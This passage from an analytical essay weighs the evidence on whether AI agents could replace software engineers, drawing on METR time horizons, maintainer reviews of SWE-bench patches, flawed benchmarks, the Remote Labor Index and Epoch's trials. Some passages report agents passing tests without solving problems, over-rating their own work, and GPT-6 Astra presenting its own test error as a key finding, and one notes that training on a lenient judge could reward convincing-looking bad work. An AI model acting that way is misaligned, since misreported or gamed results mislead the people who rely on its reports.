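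Retries can do harm when the tests are weak. Suppose an agent cannot solve a task, and its tests wrongly accept one in ten of its bad solutions. After ten independent attempts, there is a 65% chance that at least one bad solution has passed. Retrying until the tests pass therefore selects the failures that the tests miss, which are the ones that add 100 hours in the model.

### Chains of tasks

An engineer's project has many tasks that depend on each other. If each of $n$ tasks succeeds independently with probability $p$, and the project fails if any task fails, the project succeeds with probability $p^n$. A ten-task project with a 95% success rate on each task succeeds 60% of the time, and a hundred-task project with a 99% rate succeeds 37% of the time. To finish a chain of twenty tasks nine times out of ten, an agent would need a success rate of about 99.5% on each task.

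Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's data looked like the result of such a chain, but changed position in 2026. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of human work that a task contains, so its 50% horizon works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with even odds of finishing one day's work would therefore finish two days' work only a quarter of the time. The model fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number for each agent instead of two. It puts the 99% horizon at about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, not 11 seconds.

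Ord withdrew this reading in February 2026 because of Hamilton's work. The Weibull curve allows the failure rate to change during a task, and the fitted rate fell for every model Hamilton tested, though it fell faster for people. If these fits are right, a person who gets through the first part of a task rarely fails later, while an agent keeps making errors throughout, at a declining rate. Agents would also do better on very long tasks than Ord's first model predicted, and worse on short ones.

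Zhao shows that METR's horizon curves cannot establish this either. Suppose half of all tasks have a 5% risk of failure every hour and the other half have a 50% risk. In the first hour, 27.5% of runs fail. Most of the surviving runs are on the safer tasks, so the average failure rate falls to about 20% in the second hour and 15% in the third, even though no task gets safer as it goes on. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

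Zhao gave an open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48 steps. Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, lost more than 31 percentage points on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These were small models and an artificial task, but the result casts doubt on the formula $p^n$, because the success rate on a short task may be too high an estimate for the same work inside a longer one.

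Dependence between tasks can also help the agent finish more projects. If an agent understands 95% of a company's projects well enough to get every task in them right, and gets every task wrong in the other 5%, it finishes 95% of ten-task projects. With the same success rate on single tasks but independent failures, it would finish about 60%. It is unclear which effect is stronger in real engineering work. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the failure rate accelerates over long runs, the opposite of Hamilton's finding, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists how errors compound as an open question.

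### Does reliability lag behind, or just arrive later?

In May 2026, commentators said that Claude Mythos Preview had broken METR's chart. Marcus replied by objecting to the 50% bar, arguing that METR's tasks would still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% success, and even more at 95%. The objection is right about leaving agents alone. It applies less to their usefulness, since in the model above a 50% success rate can save hours when checking is quick.

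METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. In the original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Marcus accepts that the 80% chart has the same general shape. If the higher horizons do grow in parallel, then requiring more reliability delays when a company can leave agents alone with a given task, but does not prevent it.

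For the eight-hour task, it made sense to keep checking until the success rate reached 98.6%. If the 80% horizon stays at a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for the best model in early 2025, the 50% horizon would have to reach about 580 hours for agents to achieve that rate. Starting from 12 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, that means a delay of about 20 months. With the flatter curve of the hypothetical agent, the 50% horizon would have to reach about 17,000 hours, which would take a little over three years. Both estimates use the part of the curve that Kwa distrusts, and the gap between them suggests how little is known about it.

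More recent measurements make it look less certain that the trends are parallel. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and its 50% horizon was about five and a half times as long, according to figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about ten times the 80% horizon. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold, while the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold.

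Part of that widening gap may come from METR's curve. Barry tried several curves, and the one that best predicted results not used to fit it gives every agent the same slope. With that curve, the ratio for Opus 4.6 is only about five. Fithian and Nguyen also found that a shared slope predicted better than METR's separate ones on nearly every measure. This partly supports METR's reply, but a shared slope assumes the trends are parallel, and neither analysis had enough data to test that assumption at 99%.

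The estimates of 20 months and three years assume that the doubling continues throughout. But according to Naam, OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and Marcus argues that exponential growth seldom continues indefinitely. The estimates also count a success on METR's tasks as a success in a company's own code.

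## When people instead of tests judge the work

On METR's tasks, a program checks whether an agent has succeeded. In a company, a colleague usually decides by reading the change before it goes into the product. The colleague may send back working code, perhaps because it ignores the project's conventions or nobody will be able to understand it in a year. Step 2 of the argument, which goes from benchmark tasks to real work of the same length, depends on how often the program's result matches the colleague's judgment.

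Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, which OpenAI published in August 2024. An agent gets the text of a request and the code as it stood before anyone resolved it. The automatic grader then runs tests that the agent never sees. Some check that the agent has solved the problem, and others check that the rest of the program still works. The tests come from the pull request in which a programmer originally solved the problem, so that programmer's solution always passes.

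### Four maintainers and 296 pull requests

In March 2026, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu and two colleagues at METR published a comparison of this grader with project maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. They recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). The four reviewed 296 pull requests from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

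The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub, where they normally work, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. They lacked the automatic checks that usually run on a new pull request, so METR told them the code had passed the benchmark's tests.

Of the 296 solutions, 265 had passed the tests. METR assumed that a maintainer would reject any solution that failed them, and used the other 31 to check that assumption.

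As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. On average they rated the human solutions 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over finishing touches that maintainers disagree about. To adjust for these rejections, Whitfill and colleagues divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%.

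The agents' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below their test pass rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' solutions passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass. The 24-point gap has a standard error of 2.7 points, so chance can't explain it. Bias could explain a little of it, because maintainers may have recognised some of the human solutions as code already in their project. That would make the 68% acceptance rate for human solutions too high and the adjusted gap too wide.

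The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some solutions were verbose or broke the project's style rules, some damaged other parts of the program, and some did not solve the problem even though they had passed the tests. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more solutions accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 had barely more accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

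An employer would care a good deal about the difference. A verbose patch that works may need a few minutes of tidying. Unless a person catches it, a patch that passes the tests without solving the problem is the kind of failure that lost 100 hours in the previous section's delegation model.

### From 50 minutes to eight

Whitfill and colleagues also calculated time horizons from the two sets of verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes according to the tests and about eight minutes according to the maintainers, which METR calls a roughly sevenfold overstatement. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a sevenfold gap amounts to a delay of about ten months. For GPT-5 the two horizons were 39 minutes and two minutes, which would mean a delay of about 15 months. These estimates are imprecise because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, so finding the 50% point requires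 extrapolating beyond them.

There is only weak evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate is rising more slowly than the pass rate, which would make the delay grow over time. Acceptance rose more slowly by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When Whitfill and colleagues kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the pass rate. METR draws a firm conclusion only about the size of the gap.

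The agents had one attempt each and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code in response to comments and submit it again. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the complaints. If "replaced" means that agents do the work alone, the first submission is close to the right thing to measure. If it means that four engineers do the work of five, a company should count what an agent delivers after an engineer has told it what is wrong, and the study did not measure this.

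The study is also old for this field. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5, time horizons on METR's own tasks have grown from about two hours to about a working week, and later models may have narrowed the gap.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and compared five coding agents with human programmers. Projects later undid changes from OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes from people, and changes from the agent Devin about 1.3 times as often. The other three agents (Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) did not differ measurably from people. This suggests that agent code that passes review is about as durable as human code. It doesn't show that agents could do without review, because reviewers had already rejected the worst code and may have had some of the rest corrected.

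### Fixing a rejected patch

METR had tried a smaller comparison seven months earlier. In its *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of the solutions, each for a different task, and found none that a project could have merged without changes.

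All 15 had at least three kinds of fault. Only four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems and three had formatting problems. These faults are small, but the two projects are mature and have hundreds of contributors, so their standards are higher than those of many companies. Maintainers did accept some of the agents' work in the 2026 study, where the tasks were much smaller and METR had told the reviewers to ignore missing tests.

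METR also estimated how long a person would need to repair each solution. The average was 42 minutes for all solutions and 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. The tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average, so a patch that passed the tests but that nobody would merge could still have saved its reviewer about two thirds of the work, less the time spent reading it. The delegation model left such repairs out. METR describes the repair times as very rough, and the 26-minute average comes from only four patches.

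People disagree about whether faults of this kind will continue to matter. Maintainers want readable code and good documentation because a person will have to change the program later. If an agent makes the later changes too, some of these standards might become unnecessary. METR thinks this is somewhat unlikely, since clear structure and thorough tests seem useful to any large project, whoever maintains it. It also suggests that companies may learn to train models on such softer goals by having other models judge the work. The gap between test results and reviewers' judgments could then shrink even if reviewers' standards stayed the same.

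### Tests that reject good code

Automatic graders can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on 138 of the benchmark's tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is seriously flawed.

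The most common flaw was tests that required one particular way of solving the problem. One request was for a diagram tool to read the type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the request, so a correct solution fails if it gives the function any other name. Other tests check for things that weren't in the request. A request to the mathematics library SymPy described one missing root in one function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three problems with that function. Agents often fixed the problem in the request but failed the tests for the other two.

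The research group Epoch AI had put the share of flawed tasks lower, at between 5% and 10%. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, which is higher than both. Two language models read each request beside its tests and flagged 23% of the tasks because the tests required details that the request did not mention. The 30 best entries on the benchmark solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the rest, so flagged tasks account for more than 60% of the remaining failures. Some flagged tasks may simply be hard, but a good part of the apparent limit on agents' ability probably comes from the tests.

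SWE-bench Verified fails some work unfairly, but another defect inflates its scores. Its problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it probed could reproduce parts of some of them from memory. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the request alone.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Many have tests that are too strict, but the engineers who reviewed them judged that in 9.4% of all tasks the main fault was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The best models' pass rate had reached 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, the models must have passed broken tasks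 that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

Faulty tests could account for some of the gap that Whitfill and colleagues found, because they assumed that any solution that failed the tests was bad. When they checked this, a maintainer accepted a failed solution on only one of 27 tasks, though METR had not chosen the 27 at random. A generous estimate of the effect of faulty tests assumes that the agents wrote working code for all of the 16% of tasks that OpenAI found to be flawed, that the tests rejected it every time, and that maintainers would have accepted it as often as they accepted the rest. The gap would then still be about 15 points, down from 24.

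METR's time-horizon suite is less exposed to this problem than SWE-bench. Before using a task in the original suite, Kwa and colleagues made sure that at least one person had completed it from the instructions given. That rules out impossible tasks, but the grader may still reject some good solutions.

### Context: what the insiders know

Most benchmark tasks differ from the work in an engineer's queue in three ways, and the first is context. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that most outside experts lack and the task description omits. A maintainer who has seen a similar bug can guess the cause of a new one, and knows whether the organisation wants a quick patch this week or a proper repair.

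In METR's small experiment with its own code base, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Writing simple comments in ten Python files took the maintainer five minutes and an outside contractor 93. The models, all from 2024, failed in about 30 out of 30 attempts. On another five-minute job, adding a missing step that creates a folder, the contractor took 81 minutes, but OpenAI's o1 model usually succeeded. Contractors tended to lack knowledge of the tools and asked questions such as what a particular program was for. The models knew the tools but got lost in the larger code base.

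People without context also judged the results less consistently. When two maintainers scored the same submissions, their scores correlated at about 0.9. Two contractors' scores correlated at between 0.5 and 0.6, and the contractors took more than twice as long per submission. A company that wanted to keep human review but do without its experienced engineers would have to rely on the less consistent reviewers.

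Lack of context may not be a permanent obstacle, though. New employees lack it too, and Kwa and colleagues observe that they start to be useful after roughly a month. They argue that an agent with a one-month horizon, about 167 working hours, might be able to pick up context the same way. That is about two doublings from the 40-hour horizon of November 2026. The comparison with new employees works best where the knowledge is written down. In the two open-source projects that METR studied in 2025, all discussion was public, and METR was confident that the agents needed no private information. But in many companies, only the person who wrote an odd piece of code knows the reason for it.

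### Specification: whether anyone has stated the goal

A customer is more likely to write "Exports feel slow" than to specify a task such as "Exports must finish within two seconds for 10,000 rows, with the columns in their present order." To act on the customer's message, an engineer has to find out which exports the customer means, how fast would be fast enough, and whether the real complaint is that the screen doesn't show progress.

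METR's instructions belong to the first type. *RealSWE* (2026) measures how well agents do when requests are worded more like what users write. All seven models it compared solved fewer tasks from sparse requests than from the original problem statements, and each lost a similar fraction of its score. The agents also explored the code for longer, apparently to make up for the missing information. Bug repairs seemed especially hard, perhaps because the agent has to know exactly what the program should have done.

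A person in this position would usually ask for clarification. Kwa points out in METR's note on the method's limits that its time-horizon suite has no tasks in which the agent and a human talk back and forth. The suite therefore doesn't test whether an agent asks good questions when it needs to. An employer needs somebody to turn "exports feel slow" into the two-second version before an agent's benchmark success rate applies. The half-hour of specification in the delegation model represents this work, which could take longer than the coding when the request is vague.

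### Messiness: when the situation won't hold still

Suppose payments fail for a few customers every evening. No test reproduces the fault, two other teams are changing the same system, and each experiment on the live service risks an outage. Even with a clear goal and full knowledge of the code, fixing this fault is harder than fixing a bug that takes just as long on an isolated test machine.

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features of messy work, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time, and counted how many applied to each of their longer tasks. For each additional feature, the agents' success rate was about eight percentage points lower than the length of the task would predict. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 features and none had more than eight. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine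 and fifteen.

The eight-point rule can't be extended that far. It would put the success rate on a task with ten features 55 points below the average, which is below zero for any agent that averages less than 55%. The rule also explains only a quarter of the variation in success. It shows the direction of the effect, and that the suite contains little of the messiest work.

Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress was slower on the messier half of their tasks. Success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose about 40 points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. This is good evidence that messiness delays agents rather than stopping them, but only for the mild messiness that a benchmark can contain. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update still found models weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

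### Is a longer task a harder task?

Agents' success on SWE-Lancer's freelance jobs was not linked to pay. If pay reflects hours of work, agents can fail short jobs and pass long ones about as often as the reverse, so human time may not measure difficulty for agents outside METR's suite. But clients may also pay more because a job is urgent or because they misjudge how long it will take, so pay may track hours too loosely to support much of a conclusion.

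Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected much more evidence in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They kept tasks that involve text and on which a language model might save at least a tenth of the time, and turned them into 12,078 assignments. They gave each assignment to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the job rated every answer from 1 to 9, as a manager would see it. A score of 7 or more meant that the manager could use the answer without edits.

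Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers reached that standard. About half were as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The success rate fell only slightly as tasks grew longer, by 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in human time. In METR's data, Mertens and colleagues found a slope four times as steep. The table shows the effect of this difference, with the success rate on three-hour tasks set to 60% for both slopes.

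| Human time for the task | Success with the MIT slope | Success with METR's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 83% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 72% |
| 3 hours | 60% | 60% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 49% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 31% |

The length of a task strongly predicts whether an agent can do it under METR's slope, but only weakly under the MIT slope, where most of what makes a task hard must be something other than its length. The results for the occupations that include programmers were much the same as for the rest, with a success rate of 55.6% and a slope only a little steeper than average.

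Mertens and colleagues looked for a technical explanation for the difference in slope and did not find one. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data hardly changed its slope. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the MIT slope, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. They think the kind of task is the more likely cause. METR's tasks have definite right answers, such as finding a particular bug, while most of the MIT tasks are open-ended.

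When success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, time horizons are also a misleading measure of progress. If success rates on the MIT tasks rose by only three points at every length, the task length at which models succeed 60% of the time would go from about three hours to about nine. In the study's data, that length doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend. Over the same period, the best models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from 60% to a little over 70%, and at that pace the failure rate would take more than two years to halve. Both descriptions are accurate, but the change in success rate is closer to what an employer would notice. The task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time never got past about five minutes.

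If agents improve in this way, engineers will see bad answers gradually become less common on work of every length, rather than see agents suddenly master week-long tasks. Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030 if progress continues at the same pace, which they regard as a fast scenario. Under the delegation model, those rates would be high enough to justify delegating many jobs that can be checked quickly, but they would mostly fall short of the 98.6% at which it made sense to stop checking the eight-hour task.

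Maintainers judged models' work much more harshly than automatic tests did, but the workers in the MIT study were satisfied with more than half of the answers to computing and mathematical tasks that took people 20 hours on average. At the time, the best models' horizons on METR's tasks were a few hours at most. The workers were judging something less demanding, though. The models had to answer in no more than 700 words, so few of the answers can have been complete programs, and nobody had to run or maintain them. Each prompt also contained all the information the model needed, so someone had already supplied the context and specified the goal. The success rate for programmers' tasks applies after a person has done that part of the job.

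## Tests on whole projects and on work that needs judgement

In the MIT study, workers rated answers of a few hundred words. Clients and employers usually pay for something larger, such as a finished animation, a working web app or a research plan that somebody can carry out. Step 4 of the argument is that an engineer's job consists of tasks like those in the benchmarks. Tests that grade a whole product, or a decision with no single right answer, come closer to checking this. Agents do much worse on these tests than on METR's suite, but their scores have risen fast in 2026, and few of the tests involve software engineering.

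### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that freelancers have already done. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and paid them \$41 on average for a sample of past work. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding some projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects. Each consists of a client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished product. The freelancers chose what to offer and probably left out their worst work, so the standard may be higher than what clients typically get.

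The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost \$200. The average was higher, at 28.9 hours and \$633, because a few projects took more than 100 hours. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, product design, video, audio, game development and data analysis.

An agent receives the brief and the files and submits a finished product. Three people then compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. They judge the product as a whole because Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project and found that a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. The graders take about 11 minutes on average. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

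The best agent in the first round, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five and GPT-5 four. On METR's curve, GPT-5 would have at least a one-in-five chance of completing an 11.5-hour software task, but it completed only one in sixty of these projects.

The graders found poor quality in about 46% of the products, missing parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and in some sets of architectural images the house looked different from one view to the next. Many failures happened because agents could not check their own work when that meant watching a video or playing a game.

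Agents rarely failed because of the coding. They did well on interactive charts that needed only code, and some of their web games worked but had graphics below a professional standard. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether agents can do an engineer's coding, though they do show that a product can fail for reasons unrelated to its code. The index also leaves out back-end development (the servers and databases behind an app), which is nearly all that many software engineers do, because graders could not easily inspect it on their web-based platform.

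### From six projects to 38

The best score had risen sixfold by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The project counts below follow from the published rates.

| Agent | Projects completed, out of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
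| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

Import AI (2026) and The Decoder give 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. Chance could easily produce the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but it is unlikely to explain Fable 5's lead of 18 projects.

Part of the rise comes from better equipment. In the newest runs, each agent had a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes, because agents tended to be too optimistic about their own output. Fable 5 could spend up to \$150 on a project, and the other two models up to \$50. Employers can buy the equipment too, so the improvement is real, but the models alone improved less than the scores did.

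Fable 5 still fails on five projects out of six, but under the delegation model, trying it first could save time. Suppose the client spends half an hour on the brief and 12 minutes checking the result, and a professional does the job from scratch whenever the agent fails. The median project then takes about 10.4 hours of human time on average instead of 11.5. This assumes that the client catches every failure as quickly as the graders, who had a professional's version to compare against.

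Some failures are hard to catch. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking image made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the image was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice the problem.

The Center for AI Safety also built an automatic judge, an AI agent that opens both versions and decides whether a client would accept the newer one. The center set the judge's threshold so that its average acceptance rate for four earlier agents matched the human rate of 3.3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, where people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly, so it is useful for comparing them. But an employer who relied on its pass rate would expect two to three times as much acceptable work as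 the agents deliver.

The human graders may also become less dependable. They agreed with each other 94.4% of the time in 2025, but graders can easily agree when nearly all the work fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

The Center for AI Safety could not calculate time horizons from these results because agents' success stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Success on the MIT tasks also barely depended on length. The models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finish some digital art and coding work in minutes that would take a person hours. The Center accepts that longer coding tasks are harder for AI, so this result is weaker evidence against using time horizons for software than for freelance work in general.

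### A research group grades its own work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do the regular work of its own staff, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Its graders judged the work by the standard they would apply to a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand over a task only to a model that met all of its requirements.

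In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and none met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match an outside contractor at analysing a data center, which is a lower standard.

A 17-point gap between models with the same benchmark score means that the benchmarks miss something Epoch's staff care about. It doesn't establish which model is better at real work in general, because the order of the models depends on whose work the test samples. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, but found it poor at software engineering.

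Meeting 65% of the requirements also doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easy ones, as Hong and colleagues point out. The models could suggest promising research directions, for instance, but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A software engineer who made the same mistake would report a bug in the product when the fault was in the test.

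Hong found related faults in November. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias and the over-optimism of agents in the Remote Labor Index are the most awkward faults for anyone who wants to leave agents unsupervised, because an agent that can't see that its work is inferior has no reason to improve it or ask for help. A separate critic agent did help on the freelance projects, so the reviewer doesn't always have to be a person. But a separate agent can also misjudge work, as the automatic judge did with the bathroom image.

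Epoch removed basic chart-making from the task set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch removes tasks as models master them, the remaining tasks are the ones that models still fail, so the November result of "none on any task" is partly due to that selection.

### Judgement in research

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added two kinds of work that no program can grade. Models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Models also scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people.

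METR's rating of the best models at designing evaluations rose within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", yet its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. A design can be competent enough to pass for a colleague's and still not be worth running, just as an engineer can propose a sound feature that no customer needs. Faisal adds that METR had too few such tasks to predict how fast models will improve on them. Matt Putz of METR said that tasks that need judgement are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

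A single model can also do well on one kind of work and badly on another. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On an open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it had too few hard tasks to find the upper limit of the model's ability. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member.

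### Why checkable work improves faster

The usual explanation starts from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. This works best when attempts can be scored easily, quickly and correctly. A program can test a piece of code in seconds, but it may take a year to learn whether a research direction was a good one.

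The Remote Labor Index shows the problems with using either people or an AI judge to grade work. Three human graders together spend more than half an hour on one product, which is slow if a model needs thousands of scored attempts. An AI judge is faster, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work while people accepted only 6.3%, so at least 65% of the judge's passes must have been wrong. A company that trained a model on those verdicts would mostly reward work that clients reject, and the model might learn to make bad work look more convincing.

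Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It examined four measures of AI ability, and progress on three sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and companies train them with more reinforcement learning. They improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures, including METR's time horizon, consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

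Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, did not speed up. This fits the explanation less well, because a program can check its answers too. Epoch suggests that companies have not trained models for WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow only five submissions and no outside tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of earlier results, perhaps too few to detect a change. If Epoch is right, quick checking makes fast progress possible, but companies still have to train models for that kind of work.

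The freelance scores are a larger problem for the strong version of the explanation, that models can hardly improve at work that a program can't check. People judge every one of those projects, and the best score still rose sixfold in under a year. Some of the skills that models gain from checkable problems evidently carry over, so the explanation supports only the weaker claim that models improve more slowly at work that a program can't check.

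Much of software engineers' work is unusually easy to check, so agents should improve faster at it than at most other office work. They should improve more slowly at deciding what to build, or predicting which of two sound designs a team will regret in three years, because those judgements can't be scored quickly.

### Rising scores, and what the tests leave out

Optimists can reply that AI is improving quickly, so the low scores in this section may soon be out of date. The Claude models went from 65% to 82% on Epoch's tasks between the October and November reports, although OpenAI's best model stayed at 65%. Anson Ho of Epoch had earlier tried to automate his own job. AI failed at every task he gave it, but he expected that to change before the end of the decade.

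The way Epoch hands over work also means that a steady rise in scores could have sudden effects. Nothing changes for the staff while a model's score on a task rises from 65% to 95%, because someone still has to find and fix the remaining faults. Once the model meets every requirement, the staff can stop doing the task. If several tasks are at a similar level, models could meet every requirement on all of them within a few months. But the last requirements may be by far the hardest, in which case 82% is further from 100% than it looks.

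High scores would still leave part of the job untested. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. They expect progress on these benchmarks to track practical usefulness, but consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. In the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer who did the job supplied the brief, which ensures that it contains enough information to do the job. An engineer often has to get that information from a customer first.

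The index also excludes projects that require teamwork or contact with the client. This puts agents at a disadvantage in one respect, since a client who saw a draft and said "the trees look wrong" might get an acceptable video on the second attempt. But giving feedback is also human work, and somebody has to recognise which comments conflict or can't be met within the budget.

Another difficulty is that much of the evidence on judgement comes from research rather than software. METR chose its tasks because they bear on automating AI research. Software may be easier, because users complain within days about a feature that doesn't work for them, while a bad research direction can take up months of work before anyone is sure it is bad. But software may be harder at companies where good judgement depends on knowing particular customers and past decisions. A more direct test would give an agent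 a live product for several months, with real users, changing requests and a limited budget, and compare its work with that of an engineer in the same position.

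## Controlled trials with working developers

Controlled trials measure how much AI changes the work of engineers who stay in their jobs. Researchers randomly choose which developers or tasks get AI, then compare the results to find the uplift, which is how much faster or better people work with AI. If developers chose for themselves, they would use AI on the tasks that suit it, and the comparison would mostly reflect that choice. These trials are most relevant to the weakest meaning of "replaceable", that engineers work faster with AI.

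### Sixteen developers, 246 tasks

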